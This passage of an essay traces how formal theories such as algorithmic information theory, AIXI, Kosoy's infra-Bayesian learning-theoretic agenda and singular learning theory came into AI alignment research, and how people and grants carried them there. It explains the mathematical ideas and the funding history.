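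Tradition may still have influenced what each man wanted from the idea. Kolmogorov had trained in Luzin's seminar and had put probability on an axiomatic basis in 1933, so randomness was a natural concern for him. His student Leonid Levin later gave Solomonoff's weights a sounder mathematical form, and emigrated to the United States in 1978. If only the Moscow version had existed, researchers would have had the same measure of complexity but might have developed the theory of prediction later.

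### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a German physicist, turned prediction into action. In 2000, at a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, he described AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses its next action by the rule

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_T}\sum_{e_T}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_T)\!\!\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_{1:T})=e_{1:T}}\!\!2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The AIXI equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each program q is a guess about how the world works. AIXI keeps the programs that, when run on a universal computer U, turn its actions a into exactly the observations and rewards e it has received. It weights each program by its length ℓ(q), as Solomonoff did. For each possible action, it adds up the rewards r it can expect until the final step T, assuming it will also choose well later, and picks the action with the highest total. It repeats this process after each new observation and reward.

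No computer can implement AIXI, because it would have to run every program, including those that never finish. AIXI is still useful as a precise statement of what a perfectly general learner might do. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer, U. With an unlucky choice, AIXI initially assigns a probability close to 1 to being punished forever if it departs from some fixed behaviour, so it never departs from that behaviour and never gets evidence to the contrary.

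Hutter moved to the Australian National University in Canberra in 2006, where he supervised the doctorates of Leike and of Tom Everitt, who later studied agents' incentives at DeepMind. Shane Legg, whom Hutter had supervised earlier in Lugano, co-founded DeepMind. This looks like a research school, but it can't be assigned to one country. Hutter, a German, founded it in Switzerland and continued it in Australia, using mathematics from the United States and the Soviet Union, and its best-known members went to work in London.

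AIXI became important in agent foundations largely because of its flaws. It is modeled as separate from the world it acts on. Its hypotheses are all programs, and AIXI itself is not a program, so it can't represent a world that contains AIXI. It could therefore destroy its own hardware because it can't represent that hardware as part of itself. MIRI's researchers spent years on this kind of problem before the share of such work in the event record fell.

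### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that are smaller than the world they live in. In the funding appeal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says the theory should eventually let researchers prove, under clear assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works.

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. Suppose an agent receives a stream of digits in which every second digit is 0 and a much larger computer generates the rest. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for every digit. If the computer's rule is too complicated for the agent to hold in memory, none of the agent's hypotheses is true and the guarantees no longer apply.

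Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, replaces the single probability distribution in each hypothesis with a set of distributions. A hypothesis about a sequence of digits can then be "the even-numbered digits are 0, and the others could be anything", which can be true and still small enough for the agent to remember. The agent chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

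This also helps when agents interact. Two Bayesian agents could predict each other perfectly only if each had a complete model of the other, including the other's model of it. With sets, each agent can know something about its opponent and leave the rest unspecified.

Sets of probabilities make learning from evidence harder. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. An agent wins a prize if someone draws a yellow ball. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent learns this and can bet on red or black for the same prize. Planning to bet on black gives it exactly a 60 in 90 chance of winning, whatever the mix. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 30 in 90 chance, because there might be no yellow balls.

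Now the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow. If it deletes the yellow cases, red has a chance of at least one in three, while black might have none, so it switches to red and abandons its better plan. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording, for each possible mix, what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow. Mixes with few black balls have many yellow ones, so once the agent counts those wins, black is still the better bet.

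Kosoy and Appel have proved that agents can learn in such settings. In a 2024 paper, Kosoy considered an agent that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, while an opponent chooses the odds from a set belonging to that machine. The agent doesn't know the sets at first. For some families of sets, she proved a limit on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed itself had it known the sets. This limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved similar limits for a broader class of decisions.

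These theorems weaken the old requirement but don't remove it, because the world still has to fit inside one of the agent's sets. Wider sets make a fit more likely, but if a set allows anything to happen, every plan has the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Nobody has proved that a system resembling today's language models would learn this way, or that it would be safe if it did. Guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware are also missing, and *Learning Theory*, a list of research questions from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites Kosoy and asks for them.

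Two Israeli economists, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, gave the worst-case rule its standard axioms in 1989. Their article appeared in an international journal, and economists all over the world use it. To attribute Kosoy's use of the rule to a national tradition, we would need to know that she learned it from a teacher or a course in Israel. The problem she applied it to came from the same English-language discussions as MIRI's.

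Kosoy's group is also very small. Her appeal describes two people who had spent about $400,000 in a year, with money from MIRI, ARIA and several funds and donors linked to effective altruism. She was trying to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, advertised for students on LessWrong. The Israeli agenda was recruiting mostly from this international forum, so its next members could come from anywhere.

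### Books, converts and grants

| Theory | Main texts for alignment researchers | Who brought it in | Early support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Watanabe's books, in English | Gietelink Oldenziel and Murfet | Private grants |
| Algorithmic information theory | Textbooks and Hutter's 2005 book, in English | Hutter's students and MIRI | University posts |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Posts on the Alignment Forum | Kosoy | MIRI and private grants |

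All the texts were in English, and theories apparently need to be available in English before they can reach alignment. That wasn't enough, since Watanabe's first book had been out for well over a decade before anyone built an alignment agenda on it. The agenda began when one person who cared about alignment persuaded one person who understood the theory, and a few donors funded it within months.

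Grants seem to have mattered more for keeping people than for choosing ideas. Murfet was studying the theory before alignment donors had heard of it, and the money let his students stay. It needed renewing often. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for enough to extend its funding from six months to about a year. Hutter's university posts were slower to arrive but gave students several years to write a doctorate.

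### Theories that stayed out

Many formal traditions have no alignment agenda. Shun-ichi Amari, another Japanese mathematician, founded information geometry, which treats statistical models as curved spaces. It is close to Watanabe's subject, and English textbooks have covered it for decades. In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how much data a learner needs to generalise reliably. Their theory became standard in machine learning everywhere, particularly after Vapnik moved to the United States, but nobody has based a well-known alignment agenda on it or on information geometry.

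Thousands of machine-learning researchers know these two theories, so a shortage of people to introduce them to alignment probably wasn't what held them back. A likelier reason is that they don't answer the questions alignment researchers were asking. The classical Soviet bounds, for example, allow for the worst function a network could learn, and for large networks they are usually too loose to show anything about the function the network did learn.

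Murfet's first reply is the best evidence that a less familiar theory can go unused in alignment because nobody has brought it into the field. He knew singular learning theory well and had read some of the alignment literature, and he still thought one had nothing to offer the other. If Gietelink Oldenziel had given up after the unanswered email, we might now cite the theory as an example of mathematics with no relevance to alignment. So when experts in another field haven't proposed an alignment agenda, that tells us very little about whether they could.

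American theories also seem to need people to bring them into alignment research. Computational mechanics, which studies what a system must remember to predict its future, developed largely among physicists in California. Although it originated near Berkeley, it entered alignment the same way as the foreign theories, through a few people with little funding. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded a small group called Simplex to work on it, and the 2024 shallow review lists $74,000 in announced funding for the group.

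But we mostly hear about the theories that succeeded. People may have brought in dozens that led nowhere, and nobody keeps a list of them. The PIBBSS programme brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. In a discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, one participant hopes to help early ideas get some initial evidence. Programmes like this could provide such a list if they also published the ideas that failed.

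A funder could test this further by choosing twenty formal theories that have no alignment agenda, half of them from countries far from the founding hubs, and paying one expert in each to work with an alignment researcher for three months. Judges who didn't know where the theories came from could then rate the resulting proposals. If several were good, it would mean the field has been missing theories because it lacked people to introduce them. If nearly all were poor, most of the absent traditions probably had little to offer.
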